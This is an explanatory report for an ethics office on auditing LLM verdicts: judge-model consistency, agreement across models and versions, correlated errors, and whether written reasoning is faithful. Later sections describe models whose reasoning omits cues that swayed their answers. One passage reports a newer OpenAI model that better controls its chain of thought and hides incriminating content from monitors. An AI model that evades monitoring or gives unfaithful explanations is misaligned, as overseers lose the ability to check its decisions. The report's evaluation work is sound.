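Stating an ethical principle in the prompt can change a model's answers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared ten ethical prompts on trolley-style dilemmas. On average, models chose to intervene in 82 per cent of cases when given a one-sentence utilitarian slogan, but in less than 45 per cent when the prompt stressed family or the law.

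A prompt can shift a model's average decision without making the model follow the principle in every case. The deontological prompt listed rules, often including one against ever harming innocents, but in high-stakes versions of the dilemmas the models' decisions switched to weighing consequences. Answer and explanation conflicted in 14 per cent of cases under this prompt, the highest rate of the ten prompts, and in fewer than 6 per cent under the utilitarian and virtue prompts. If this pattern carries over to workplace cases, an absolute prohibition is most likely to fail where an organisation most needs it to hold, in cases where breaking it would do a lot of good.

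Training can have a stronger effect than a prompt. In *MoralReason* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, initially scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology on unfamiliar cases. After training on utilitarian reasoning, its deontology and virtue ethics scores fell to 0.014 and 0.022. If the three scores still sum to one, its utilitarianism score rose to about 0.96. Training also worked for deontology but produced no improvement for virtue ethics, perhaps because that score was already the highest. An office that only writes prompts can't get this effect, and it probably wouldn't want a model that ignored everything outside one theory.

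### One rule, or all 57

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that models interpret a rule in a company's code differently when other rules surround it, even though a code is far more specific than an ethical theory and should leave less room for interpretation. They tested six judge models, which decide whether another AI system's response breaks a rule, on a list of 57 one-line headings adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, such as "Do not lie" and "Be warm". The judges checked 500 conversations against the whole list in one call and against each rule in a separate call, repeating every call five times.

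In one conversation, a parent asked for a simple answer on whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old who wouldn't sleep. The response gave a typical dose, called short-term use generally safe, and said "I'd probably try it for a few weeks". When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the response against only one of the 57 rules, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", it found a breach because the response recommended a medicine and a dose for a particular child. When it checked all 57 rules together, it considered the same point, called the missing disclaimer "maybe a minor concern", and found no breaches. In the combined check, it seems to have looked for serious problems rather than for any breach of a rule.

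To measure such mismatches, Liao and colleagues scored a breach as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no breach as 0. If $Y_C$ is the verdict on the whole code and $Y_i$ the verdict on rule $i$ in its own call, the judge is consistent when

$$Y_C = \max_i Y_i$$

On this definition, breaching any rule counts as breaching the code. If no rule is breached but the verdict on any rule is "unsure", the overall verdict is "unsure". With two-rule codes, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations, compared with roughly 40 to 80 per cent with all 57 rules. All six judges became less consistent as the code grew.

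Depending on the judge, between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules showed a statistically significant change, and in nearly all of these the judge found fewer breaches when it had the whole code. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational", where leniency does little harm. But the judges also became more lenient on "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", which OpenAI puts in its highest category.

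### Too lenient together, or too strict apart?

These results don't show which verdict was right, because the 57 rules have no reference verdicts to check against. A judge that sees only one rule may apply it too broadly. For example, Gemma-4-31B checked advice to someone who felt unreal against only the rule on preventing imminent harm. The advice included gently touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle to trigger the gag reflex. After weighing both sides at length, Gemma leaned towards finding a breach, which seems harsh.

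In another case, checking the rules separately looks better. A "buzzed" passenger asked whether to take the wheel from a drunker driver, and the response told her to do so immediately. When GPT-OSS-120B checked only the rule on illicit behaviour, it found that the response encouraged such behaviour. When it checked all 57 rules together, it dismissed the problem in one line, on the grounds that the advice encouraged safety.

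The definition of consistency also accounts for some of the increase with the size of the code. Suppose that each separate check has a small probability $e$ of reporting a breach that isn't there, and that these errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm among $K$ rules is

$$1-(1-e)^K$$

With $e$ at 2 per cent, this is 4 per cent for two rules and 68 per cent for 57. Inconsistency would therefore rise steeply with the number of rules, even if the judge's verdict on the whole code were always right. Overly strict separate checks could explain why individual rules shifted towards leniency, but random variation can't.

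Reading a rule in light of the rules around it can be legitimate. Liao and colleagues point out that lawyers have principles that a text must be read as a whole and that its provisions should be read as compatible where possible. Legal systems also state which law prevails in a conflict. But a judge model settles such conflicts without indicating that it has done so, and an absolute rule can become one consideration among many without anyone deciding that it should.

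The 57 rules also gave unusually little detail. "Regulated advice" had no definition, so the judge had to supply one. Liao and colleagues argue that longer, more complicated codes would cause even more trouble. They may be right, but a real code of conduct usually includes definitions and examples, which could make it easier to apply.

### What reduced the inconsistency

Asking the judge to work through the rules did not reliably reduce inconsistency. Liao and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that encouraged the judge to consider each rule and one that forced it to record a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict. They also tested OpenAI's original ranking of the rules, in which higher rules override lower ones. The table shows how the forced prompt and the ranking affected inconsistency.

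| Judge | Verdict on every rule | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | lower | lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | lower | lower |
| Olmo-3-32B | lower | no significant change |
| Gemma-4-31B | no change reported | lower |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | higher | higher |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | higher | higher |

Under the forced prompt, the judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they had written in the same call, but often contradicted the verdicts they gave when they checked the rules separately. The judges added up their findings correctly, but they read individual rules differently. An auditor therefore can't treat a list of 57 findings with a matching conclusion as evidence that the judge read each rule as it would have when checking that rule separately.

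Further training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B for overall verdicts that matched its own separate checks, and its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 71 to 38 per cent. Only 3.7 per cent of its verdicts on individual rules changed, compared with 36.4 per cent of its overall verdicts. The training made the model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Liao and colleagues could equally have trained the separate checks to match the overall verdicts, and they say the system's designer should make that choice openly.

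Clearer rules helped too, with no change to the model. In an automated procedure, Gemma rewrote the rules, searched for cases where they were still ambiguous, and rewrote them again. The researchers ran the procedure ten times and kept the two versions that scored best in training. On 500 new conversations, these versions changed 17.8 and 21.4 per cent of cases from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4 per cent from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions had gained rules that set priorities among the other rules and created exemptions from them. However, Gemma was the only judge in this test, and OpenAI's ranking helped Gemma but made two other judges worse. An office that rewrites its code should test the new version on the model it actually uses, and someone with authority over the code should check that the rewriting hasn't changed the policy.

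### Forty rules in one call, or forty calls

Suppose the manufacturing company has a 40-rule code of conduct. Rule 12 forbids paid work for a supplier, rule 27 commits the company to respecting employees' private time, and rule 33 lets the ethics office approve minor outside interests. If the model checks the whole code in one call, it may return "allow with conditions" because the purchasing officer's job is small, takes place at weekends and was honestly disclosed. If it checks rule 12 alone, almost the only relevant fact is that a supplier pays the officer, so it will probably report a breach. The decision could therefore depend on which method the ethics office chose when it set up the software.

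Rule-by-rule checking ties each finding to a specific rule, so the purchasing officer can dispute the finding and the auditor can rerun the check. But for 300 disclosures a year, the office would make 12,000 calls instead of 300, or 60,000 if it ran each check five times. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Liao and colleagues estimate that hosted models cost $985 for their entire study, in which the main comparison alone needed 142,500 single-rule checks per judge.

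False alarms are a more serious problem. If each check wrongly reports a breach 2 per cent of the time, 55 per cent of harmless disclosures will trigger at least one false alarm when checked against 40 rules. The office can reduce this by deciding in advance which rules apply to outside work. With eight such rules, the figure falls to 15 per cent. The office should estimate the error rate for each rule using past disclosures that its own officers considered harmless.

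Checking each rule separately can also miss exceptions, because a model given only rule 12 can't account for rule 33, which might permit the job. When Liao and colleagues checked rules separately, they included any other rule that the target rule explicitly mentioned, along with any rules about priority. The office would have to do the same, after adding the cross-references that its code leaves out.

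Finally, the office needs a written rule for turning many findings into one verdict. Under the study's formula, any breach decides the verdict, which suits a code of absolute prohibitions. Using it here would lead the office to refuse people whom rule 33 allows. The office might instead adopt an ordered list and apply the first line that fits.

| Findings on the relevant rules | Verdict |
|---|---|
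| Two rules conflict and the code doesn't say which prevails | refer |
| Breach of an absolute rule | refuse |
| Any rule "unsure" | refer |
| Breach of a rule that allows exceptions, and conditions would remove the problem | allow with conditions |
| Any other breach | refer |
| No breach | allow |

Ordinary software can apply such a list once the findings are in a fixed form, including any conflict between rules and whether conditions would work. The same findings then always produce the same verdict. But the order of the lines needs the same approval as any values named in the prompt, because swapping the second and third would turn some automatic refusals into referrals.

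It would be cheaper to check the whole code in one call, check only the absolute rules separately, and refer every case in which the two checks disagree. This might still produce many referrals. Even when Liao and colleagues counted only missed breaches of the highest-ranking rules and overall breaches that no separate check supported, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20 per cent of conversations. Many of those conversations came from collections of odd or difficult cases, so routine disclosures may cause fewer disagreements. The office can find out by running both methods on last year's files before it decides how many ethics officers it needs.

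## Do different models, and later versions of one model, agree?

Current models reach the same verdict on most clear cases but often differ on contested ones. A new version of a model can differ from its predecessor as much as from a competitor's model. Disagreement is useful when the ethics office asks a second model to check the first one's refusals, because it can expose mistakes. But when the office has to replace its model, because of a new supplier or a withdrawn version, it hopes the new model will reach the same verdicts as the old one.

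As with rewordings, an auditor has to compare any disagreement between models with the noise floor, because each model's answers also vary between runs.

### Philosophy Bench

Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test by Benedict Brady, presents models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with 100 everyday situations in which a duty conflicts with a good outcome. In one, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decide by majority vote whether each response leans towards duties or outcomes.

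The recent Claude models gave the most weight to duties. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of the requests that would have violated a duty. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, where it tended to refuse a task rather than break a norm. Grok 4.2 gave the most weight to outcomes. It carried out requests that other models refused and said little about the ethics. OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8 per cent), but they mostly followed the user's preferences and avoided moral vocabulary.

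These large differences may not reflect differences in moral judgement. Grok's score could reflect obedience, because a model that simply obeyed its user would break duties as readily as one that had weighed the consequences. The ethics office also asks for a verdict on somebody else's conduct rather than help with it, and a model might hand over the customer data but still call the handover a breach if asked. The scoring could also be biased, because all three judges come from companies whose models were being tested, and a majority vote can't remove a preference that the judges share.

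The results on system prompts matter more to an office that plans to change supplier. Brady used system prompts to tell the models to favour duties or to favour outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, and it refused more often with either prompt. In every model family, the prompt about duties made the model much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means, while the prompt about outcomes had a weaker effect in the other direction. The deontological prompt in *Pull or Not to Pull?* was less effective because models stopped following it when the stakes rose, but trolley problems have far higher stakes than most office requests. If the ethics office had added "apply the policy strictly" to correct a lenient model, it couldn't assume that the instruction would work the same way on a replacement. The same sentence might have little effect on one model and far too much on another.

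### Agreement on the choice, disagreement in the reasons

An earlier audit, *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), found much more agreement among seven models: GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1, Perplexity, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek R1. The researchers wrote six new dilemmas so that the models couldn't draw on published discussions of them, and typically offered four options for each.

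| Dilemma | Models making the most common choice | Average stated confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The Silent Algorithm | 7 of 7 | 8.6 |
| The Whispering Cure | 6 of 7 | 8.9 |
| The Fake Cure | 6 of 7 | 8.6 |
| The Memory Maker | 6 of 7 | 8.1 |
| The Hidden Refugee | 5 of 7 | 7.1 |
| The Starving Outpost | 4 of 7 | 8.0 |

Neuman and colleagues conclude that the models generally make similar choices, and 34 of the 42 choices matched the most common one for their dilemma. For an office that wants to replace one model with another, agreement between pairs of models is more relevant, and it is lower. Across every pair and every dilemma, 85 of 126 comparisons agree, or 67 per cent. This is well above the 25 per cent expected from random choices among four options, and similar to the 63 to 77 per cent that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found between pairs of models on Reddit dilemmas. Even so,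 a randomly chosen replacement would change about one choice in three. Gemini 2 made three of the eight choices that differed from the most common one, and without it pairwise agreement rises to 79 per cent. With only six dilemmas, one unusual model or story has a large effect on the result.

The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of disagreement. They split four to three on the survival story "The Starving Outpost" but reported an average confidence of 8.0.

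GPT-4o then graded all seven models' explanations from 0 to 100 on analytic quality, breadth, depth, decisiveness and consistency. It gave itself the highest average, 88.8, and DeepSeek R1 the lowest, 73.0. Favouritism may not explain the order, because Neuman and colleagues report similar rankings from other graders and say that GPT-4o had placed itself in the middle or at the bottom in earlier comparisons. The consistency grade is a bigger problem for an auditor. The audit defines consistency as giving the same reasoning and decision when asked again, which can be measured by rerunning the cases and counting the changes. A grade of 88 from another model is only a judgement of the text, so the ethics office can't use it to work out how many employees would have received a different verdict.

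Mahajan (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, looked more closely at the reasons, using conflicts that a company might really face: public safety against confidentiality, corporate responsibility against whistleblowing, and the transparency of a system against its protection. Three open-weight models (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B) answered each of three scenarios ten times, which gave 90 responses. Software then scored every response on eleven ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism, care ethics and justice. If $s_i$ measures how closely the response's sentences resemble a few model statements of perspective $i$, and $d_i$ how much of that perspective's vocabulary it uses, the score is

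$$v_i = s_i + 0.4\,d_i$$

and the eleven scores are then rescaled to add up to one.

The models' styles differed by more than chance would explain, and the responses fell into three groups, which Mahajan calls rule-based, balanced and pragmatic. The grouping depends partly on the method. When Mahajan removed the vocabulary scores and regrouped the responses, the new groups matched the original ones with an adjusted Rand index of 0.475. Mahajan reads this as confirmation, but the score is only about halfway between chance (0) and a perfect match (1).

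These profiles describe a model's language, not its decision. "Report the defect, because the code requires it" and "report the defect, because someone could be hurt" have different profiles but the same verdict. Counting vocabulary also can't distinguish "loyalty matters here" from "loyalty doesn't matter here". Mahajan's results are therefore compatible with those of Neuman and colleagues, because models can recommend the same action and argue for it in different terms. The difference would affect an employee who appeals, since the reasons in the refusal letter would depend on which model the office had bought.

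### How the choice of cases decides the result

Agreement rates depend heavily on how many hard cases a test includes. Over Madur's 100 scenarios, five models had high agreement with reasoning off (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). On the 21 scenarios where at least one model dissented, alpha was 0.08, close to chance.

The second figure is low largely because Madur picked only scenarios on which the models disagreed. Five models form ten pairs. If they split four to one over a yes-or-no verdict, six pairs agree, and if they split three to two, four do. Agreement in such a set therefore can't exceed 60 per cent, which limits alpha to about 0.2 whatever the scenarios are about. On average 5.4 pairs agreed, so in roughly 15 of the 21 scenarios one model differed from the other four.

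The same selection makes reasoning look more helpful than it probably is. With reasoning on, the average on those 21 scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs. But some of the original splits must have been due to chance, and such splits tend not to recur in a new set of runs. Alpha over all the scenarios rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, so the models lost some agreement on the 79 scenarios where they had been unanimous.

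An ethics office will see the same effect in its own figures. Suppose two models agree on 98 per cent of 270 routine disclosures and on half of 30 difficult ones. The supplier can truthfully report 93 per cent agreement, while an auditor who looks only at appeals finds that the models agree on about half. The office should calculate agreement separately for routine and difficult cases, and sort them before it sees the models' verdicts, for instance by asking an ethics officer which files look difficult.

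The form of a question can also make models with similar views give different answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models, sometimes asking whether they approved of an act and sometimes whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off favored the word "no" and the option printed last so strongly that it endorsed an act 91 percentage points less often when "yes" expressed the endorsement than when "no" did. For GPT-5.6 Luna the difference was only 8 points. Comparing the two with a single approval question would have made Sonnet look far stricter. But when the models rated each course of action on numerical scales instead, Sonnet's ratings were close to the group average. Gemini 3 Flash ranked the dilemmas differently from the other models under every form of the question, so its disagreement seems to be real.

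Huang also had models state a decision in their own words and used a separate model to classify it. Two such classifiers, from different companies, agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses. When both found a clear decision, they never assigned the response to opposite courses. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sorted free-form replies much less reliably, probably because their models gave general advice that had to be sorted into five categories, while Huang described two courses and asked for a choice. An office that wants to compare suppliers could use Huang's method, but it would have to check how well a classifier handles four verdicts, especially how well it distinguishes "allow" from "allow with conditions".

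### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

The office also has to know which models it is comparing. Providers sell some models as dated snapshots and others under an alias, a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. A prompt sent to an alias in March and again in October may reach two different models, even if the office hasn't changed its software. The office can't always tell from a name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Madur's list includes `claude-sonnet-4-6`, `gpt-5.5` and `gemini-3-flash-preview`, none of which contains a date, so the office can only find out whether they are fixed from the provider's documentation.

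A model's behaviour can still change while its identifier stays the same, as Huang and Himmelreich each document. Huang also found that command-line programs for querying models can add material to a request, so the office could change its prompt without realising it by updating such a program. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found marked changes on several tasks between the March and June versions of GPT-4, though those versions had separate names.

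Retirement, when the provider stops serving a version, is easier to notice and impossible to reverse. Notice periods vary between providers, between finished models and previews, and sometimes between the provider and a cloud company that resells the same model, so the terms that apply are those in the office's own contract. Suppose the contract requires 60 days' notice. The model refuses the bookkeeping job in March, the provider announces in June that the version will close in August, and the purchasing officer appeals in October. Nobody can rerun the case on the model that decided it, and running it on the successor can't show whether the refusal was a fluke.

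An office that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model, such as one of the three that Mahajan tested, doesn't depend on a retirement date, but it has to keep the serving software and settings along with the weights. Settings can go out of date even when a hosted model stays available. Madur notes that Anthropic began recommending a different way of requesting reasoning soon after his experiment, though the old way still worked.

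### What changes between versions

Huang tested three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with reasoning turned off. The bias towards the word "no" was very strong in Sonnet 4.5 and much weaker in Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 5 had a slight bias towards "yes". If this carried over to workplace cases, an office that asked "Is this job acceptable?" would get more approvals after the upgrade, and one that asked "Does this job breach the policy?" would get more refusals, even though the model's assessment of the job had not changed.

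Sonnet 5 instead had a bias towards whichever answer affirmed the question, even when the options were labelled A and B and Huang had balanced their order. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had looked nearly free of bias on the approval question, had the largest such bias in the group. Sonnet 4.5 had shown no clear sign of it, so a test designed to catch Sonnet 4.5's fault could miss Sonnet 5's. Retesting after a version change therefore needs to cover more than the cases that failed last time.

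Companies can also change what their models are willing to do, and they do so in different directions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for things such as radicalisation. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied, an improvement on their predecessors, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request and did worse than before. Because the requests were extreme, the results are weak evidence about conflicts of interest, but they are a reason not to assume that a newer version is more cautious.

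In Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, an animal-welfare test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored worst of all the models tested, and the next version, Opus 4.6, scored best. Faunalytics believes this happened because Anthropic added a sentence about not harming animals to the written principles it uses to shape the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that, and the difference in scores might be small despite the move from last place to first. If the explanation is right, though, a supplier can change how a model judges a whole class of cases by editing a document that the ethics office has never read.

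### How much does a second opinion add?

A second model that agrees with the refusal gives the office independent support only if the two models make their mistakes for unrelated reasons. Neuman and colleagues expected their seven models to answer alike because they assumed that all seven had learned from much the same web text. One of the seven, Perplexity, uses other companies' models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, so a customer who used it to check one of those might be consulting the same model twice.

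Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They looked only at questions both models got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on the right answers.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
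| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. They were also more likely to do so if both were accurate overall, even if they were unrelated. On Helm, agreement on errors was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more. Two models, one sold by Google and the other by Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Buying models from two good suppliers therefore does not guarantee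 independent errors.

The random baseline somewhat overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and unrelated models might choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair's wrong answers coincide with how often those of the remaining models do on the same question. Each model also answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of runs for each pair of models. If one model is wrong in two runs and the other in three, always with the same answer, then six pairings share an error and 19 contain at least one, so the rate of shared failure is 6 in 19, or 32 per cent. This rate also counts pairings where only one model is wrong, so it is a better guide than Kim and colleagues' figure to how many errors a second model would catch.

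Hiring is closer to the ethics office's work than an exam is. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of the agreement was correct, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another to rate them more accurately.

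A short calculation shows what this does to a second opinion. Let $e$ be the share of disclosures that each model gets wrong, $c$ the probability that the second model is wrong when the first is, and $h$ the probability that they then give the same wrong verdict. When the two models agree, the probability that they are both mistaken is

$$\frac{ech}{1-2e+ec+ech}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 10 per cent, and their errors are independent and fall at random on the three wrong verdicts, then $c$ (the chance that one model is wrong when the other is) is 0.1 and $h$ (the chance that two wrong models give the same verdict) is one third. Only 0.4 per cent of the agreed verdicts are then wrong. If instead $c$ is 0.6, an invented figure, and $h$ is 0.6, as on Helm, 4 per cent are wrong. Agreement still makes a verdict more likely to be right, but the share of agreed verdicts that are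 wrong is ten times as high as with independent errors.

With 300 disclosures, the correlated models would disagree on about 31. An ethics officer who reviewed those would find 19 of the first model's 30 mistakes but miss the other 11, which would be among the cases where the models agreed. The office can't calculate these figures for its own models without knowing which verdicts are wrong, and disputed conflicts of interest have no answer key. It can have an officer judge a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the models' verdicts, which would at least show how often both models differ from the person whose judgement they are supposed to apply.

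## Does the written reasoning show how the verdict was reached?

Written reasoning sometimes includes the factor that decided the verdict, but tests keep finding cases where it omits something that changed the model's answer. The explanation in the purchasing officer's file may be accurate, but an auditor can't assume so. Its value as evidence also depends on when the model wrote it, and whether the model wrote it.

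### What the log may contain

The ethics office asks the model for the verdict first, so the explanation in its log was written after the verdict. The explanation is good evidence of the grounds the company gave the employee, and the auditor can check those grounds against the policy and the disclosure. But it is weak evidence of what caused the refusal, because the model would probably have explained "allow with conditions" just as fluently if the random draw had produced that verdict.

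Reasoning written before the verdict could have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did. Lanham, Chen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that a model's conclusion may already be fixed before it writes the reasoning. A prompt like Cooper and Velásquez's narration prompt makes the written reasoning fuller but doesn't show whether the verdict depends on it.

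With many current models, the office gets at most a summary of the reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit it by default. The full reasoning is returned only in encrypted form. Customers can't turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5, so its verdict may follow hidden reasoning even when the prompt asks for the verdict first.

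Suppose the summary for the bookkeeping case doesn't mention the purchasing officer's nationality. Either the reasoning never mentioned it or the summarising model dropped it, and the auditor can't tell which. Anthropic describes the summaries as preserving the key ideas, but customers can't check this. The office can't rely on asking Claude to copy its reasoning into the answer either, because several recent models may refuse. It can still ask for an explanation that applies the policy to the facts, but that explanation is a separate text from the reasoning.

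### Planting a cue

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a simple model of what an auditor would like to know. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, the prompt affects the answer by way of the reasoning:

$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

If the prompt can also affect the answer directly ($P \rightarrow A$), bypassing the written reasoning, the reasoning can look plausible and match the answer even when something else in the prompt decided it.

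In the most common test for a shortcut, the researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The researcher takes only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The ethics office could run this test by adding "the head of purchasing would prefer a refusal" to 100 disclosures, since the policy gives that preference no weight. If 20 verdicts change to "refuse" and five of the 20 explanations mention the head of purchasing, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. But if the noise floor is four, meaning that four verdicts would have changed to "refuse" on an ordinary rerun, the hint caused only about 16 of the changes, and the rate among those is about 31 per cent.

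Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that suggested answers and similar features swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them.

The same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions from eight collections, cut its reasoning short after each sentence, and asked for the answer again. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three collections of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. The model answered 96 per cent of the easiest science collection correctly with or without reasoning, while in algebra the reasoning raised its accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent.

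Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. Their results on logic questions don't fully fit this explanation, because reasoning barely improved accuracy but still changed many answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty. If this also holds for ethical questions, which neither paper establishes, a model's written explanation would mostly have little effect on its verdict about routine disclosures and more effect on its verdict about difficult ones.

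### How often do reasoning models mention the cue?

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't take length as evidence that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

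Young then gave the same kinds of cue to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a cue and once with each of the six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

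The rates depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges the cue. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that flattered the user's own opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. A difference in method could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two models, but not the gap between 40 and 90 per cent.

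Where the acknowledgement appears matters more to an ethics office. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the working texts acknowledged the cue, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. Keyword counts can also treat a passing mention of the cue as an acknowledgement. In each case, an office that sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements in the working text.

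A newer model can be harder to check than an older one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better able to control what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

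These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, which no ethics office would do. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it rates Astra as better aligned overall than its predecessor. The results therefore don't show that Astra would misstate its reasons for refusing a weekend job. But they do weaken the case for relying on the written reasoning, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

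### Is an omission a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out a cue and still be faithful in what it includes. Any explanation in ordinary language compresses an enormous calculation, so it has to omit something. On this view, the cue test often classifies reasoning as unfaithful when it is only incomplete.

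They ran the test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the reasoning counted as unfaithful. In those cases, they then replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time, and in one setting 60 per cent, so the text had influenced some of the answers even though it never mentioned the cue.

They also drew up to 128 answers to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of a given number would mention the cue. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, the probability was close to 90 per cent with 16 answers. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. When the cue was a pattern of black squares or a piece of hidden metadata, extra answers made almost no difference for any model.

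The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because small chances add up over many answers. If each answer has only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, 16 answers have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one mention. The purchasing officer's file contains only one explanation, which may well leave the cue out.

Zaman and Srivastava are probably right that when an explanation omits a cue, researchers shouldn't infer that the rest of the reasoning is fake. But whether the explanation is unfaithful or incomplete matters less to the auditor. If the head of purchasing's preference tipped the verdict, the explanation has left out the one fact that would win the appeal.

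An auditor who can't see any hidden reasoning can still test the explanation by removing the supplier relationship from the disclosure. *Position* (2026) describes the general method, which is to change whichever factor was given as decisive. Suppose the auditor runs each version ten times. If refusals fall from ten to one, the relationship affects the verdict, which matches the explanation. If they fall only to nine, the relationship wasn't necessary for refusal, though it may have been one of two sufficient reasons, the other being, for example, the officer's working hours. The test shows what the model tends to respond to, which is usually as close as anyone can get to the cause of one past run.

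### Switching between ethical theories

Moral explanations are especially easy to write well, regardless of what caused the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for the worry that models have learned to sound as if they are reasoning morally, when the reasons they give don't cause their answers. Reasoning that keeps changing its moral basis may be a sign of this problem.

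Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identifying the moral issue, considering intentions and context, looking at the case from several perspectives, and reaching a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on what people could agree to. The framework with the most points counted as dominant.

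The dominant framework changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Between 16.4 and 17.8 per cent of the reasoning sequences kept the same framework throughout. The paper's abstract mentions six models, but these figures come from the three named above.

These changes are less chaotic than they look. If the dominant framework were picked at random from five at each step, it would change 80 per cent of the time. The measure also exaggerates small movements. The top score was typically about 35 points out of 100, so if one step scored 35 for duties and 30 for consequences, and the next reversed those scores, that would count as a complete switch. The third step asked for several perspectives, which may be why all three models became more utilitarian there.

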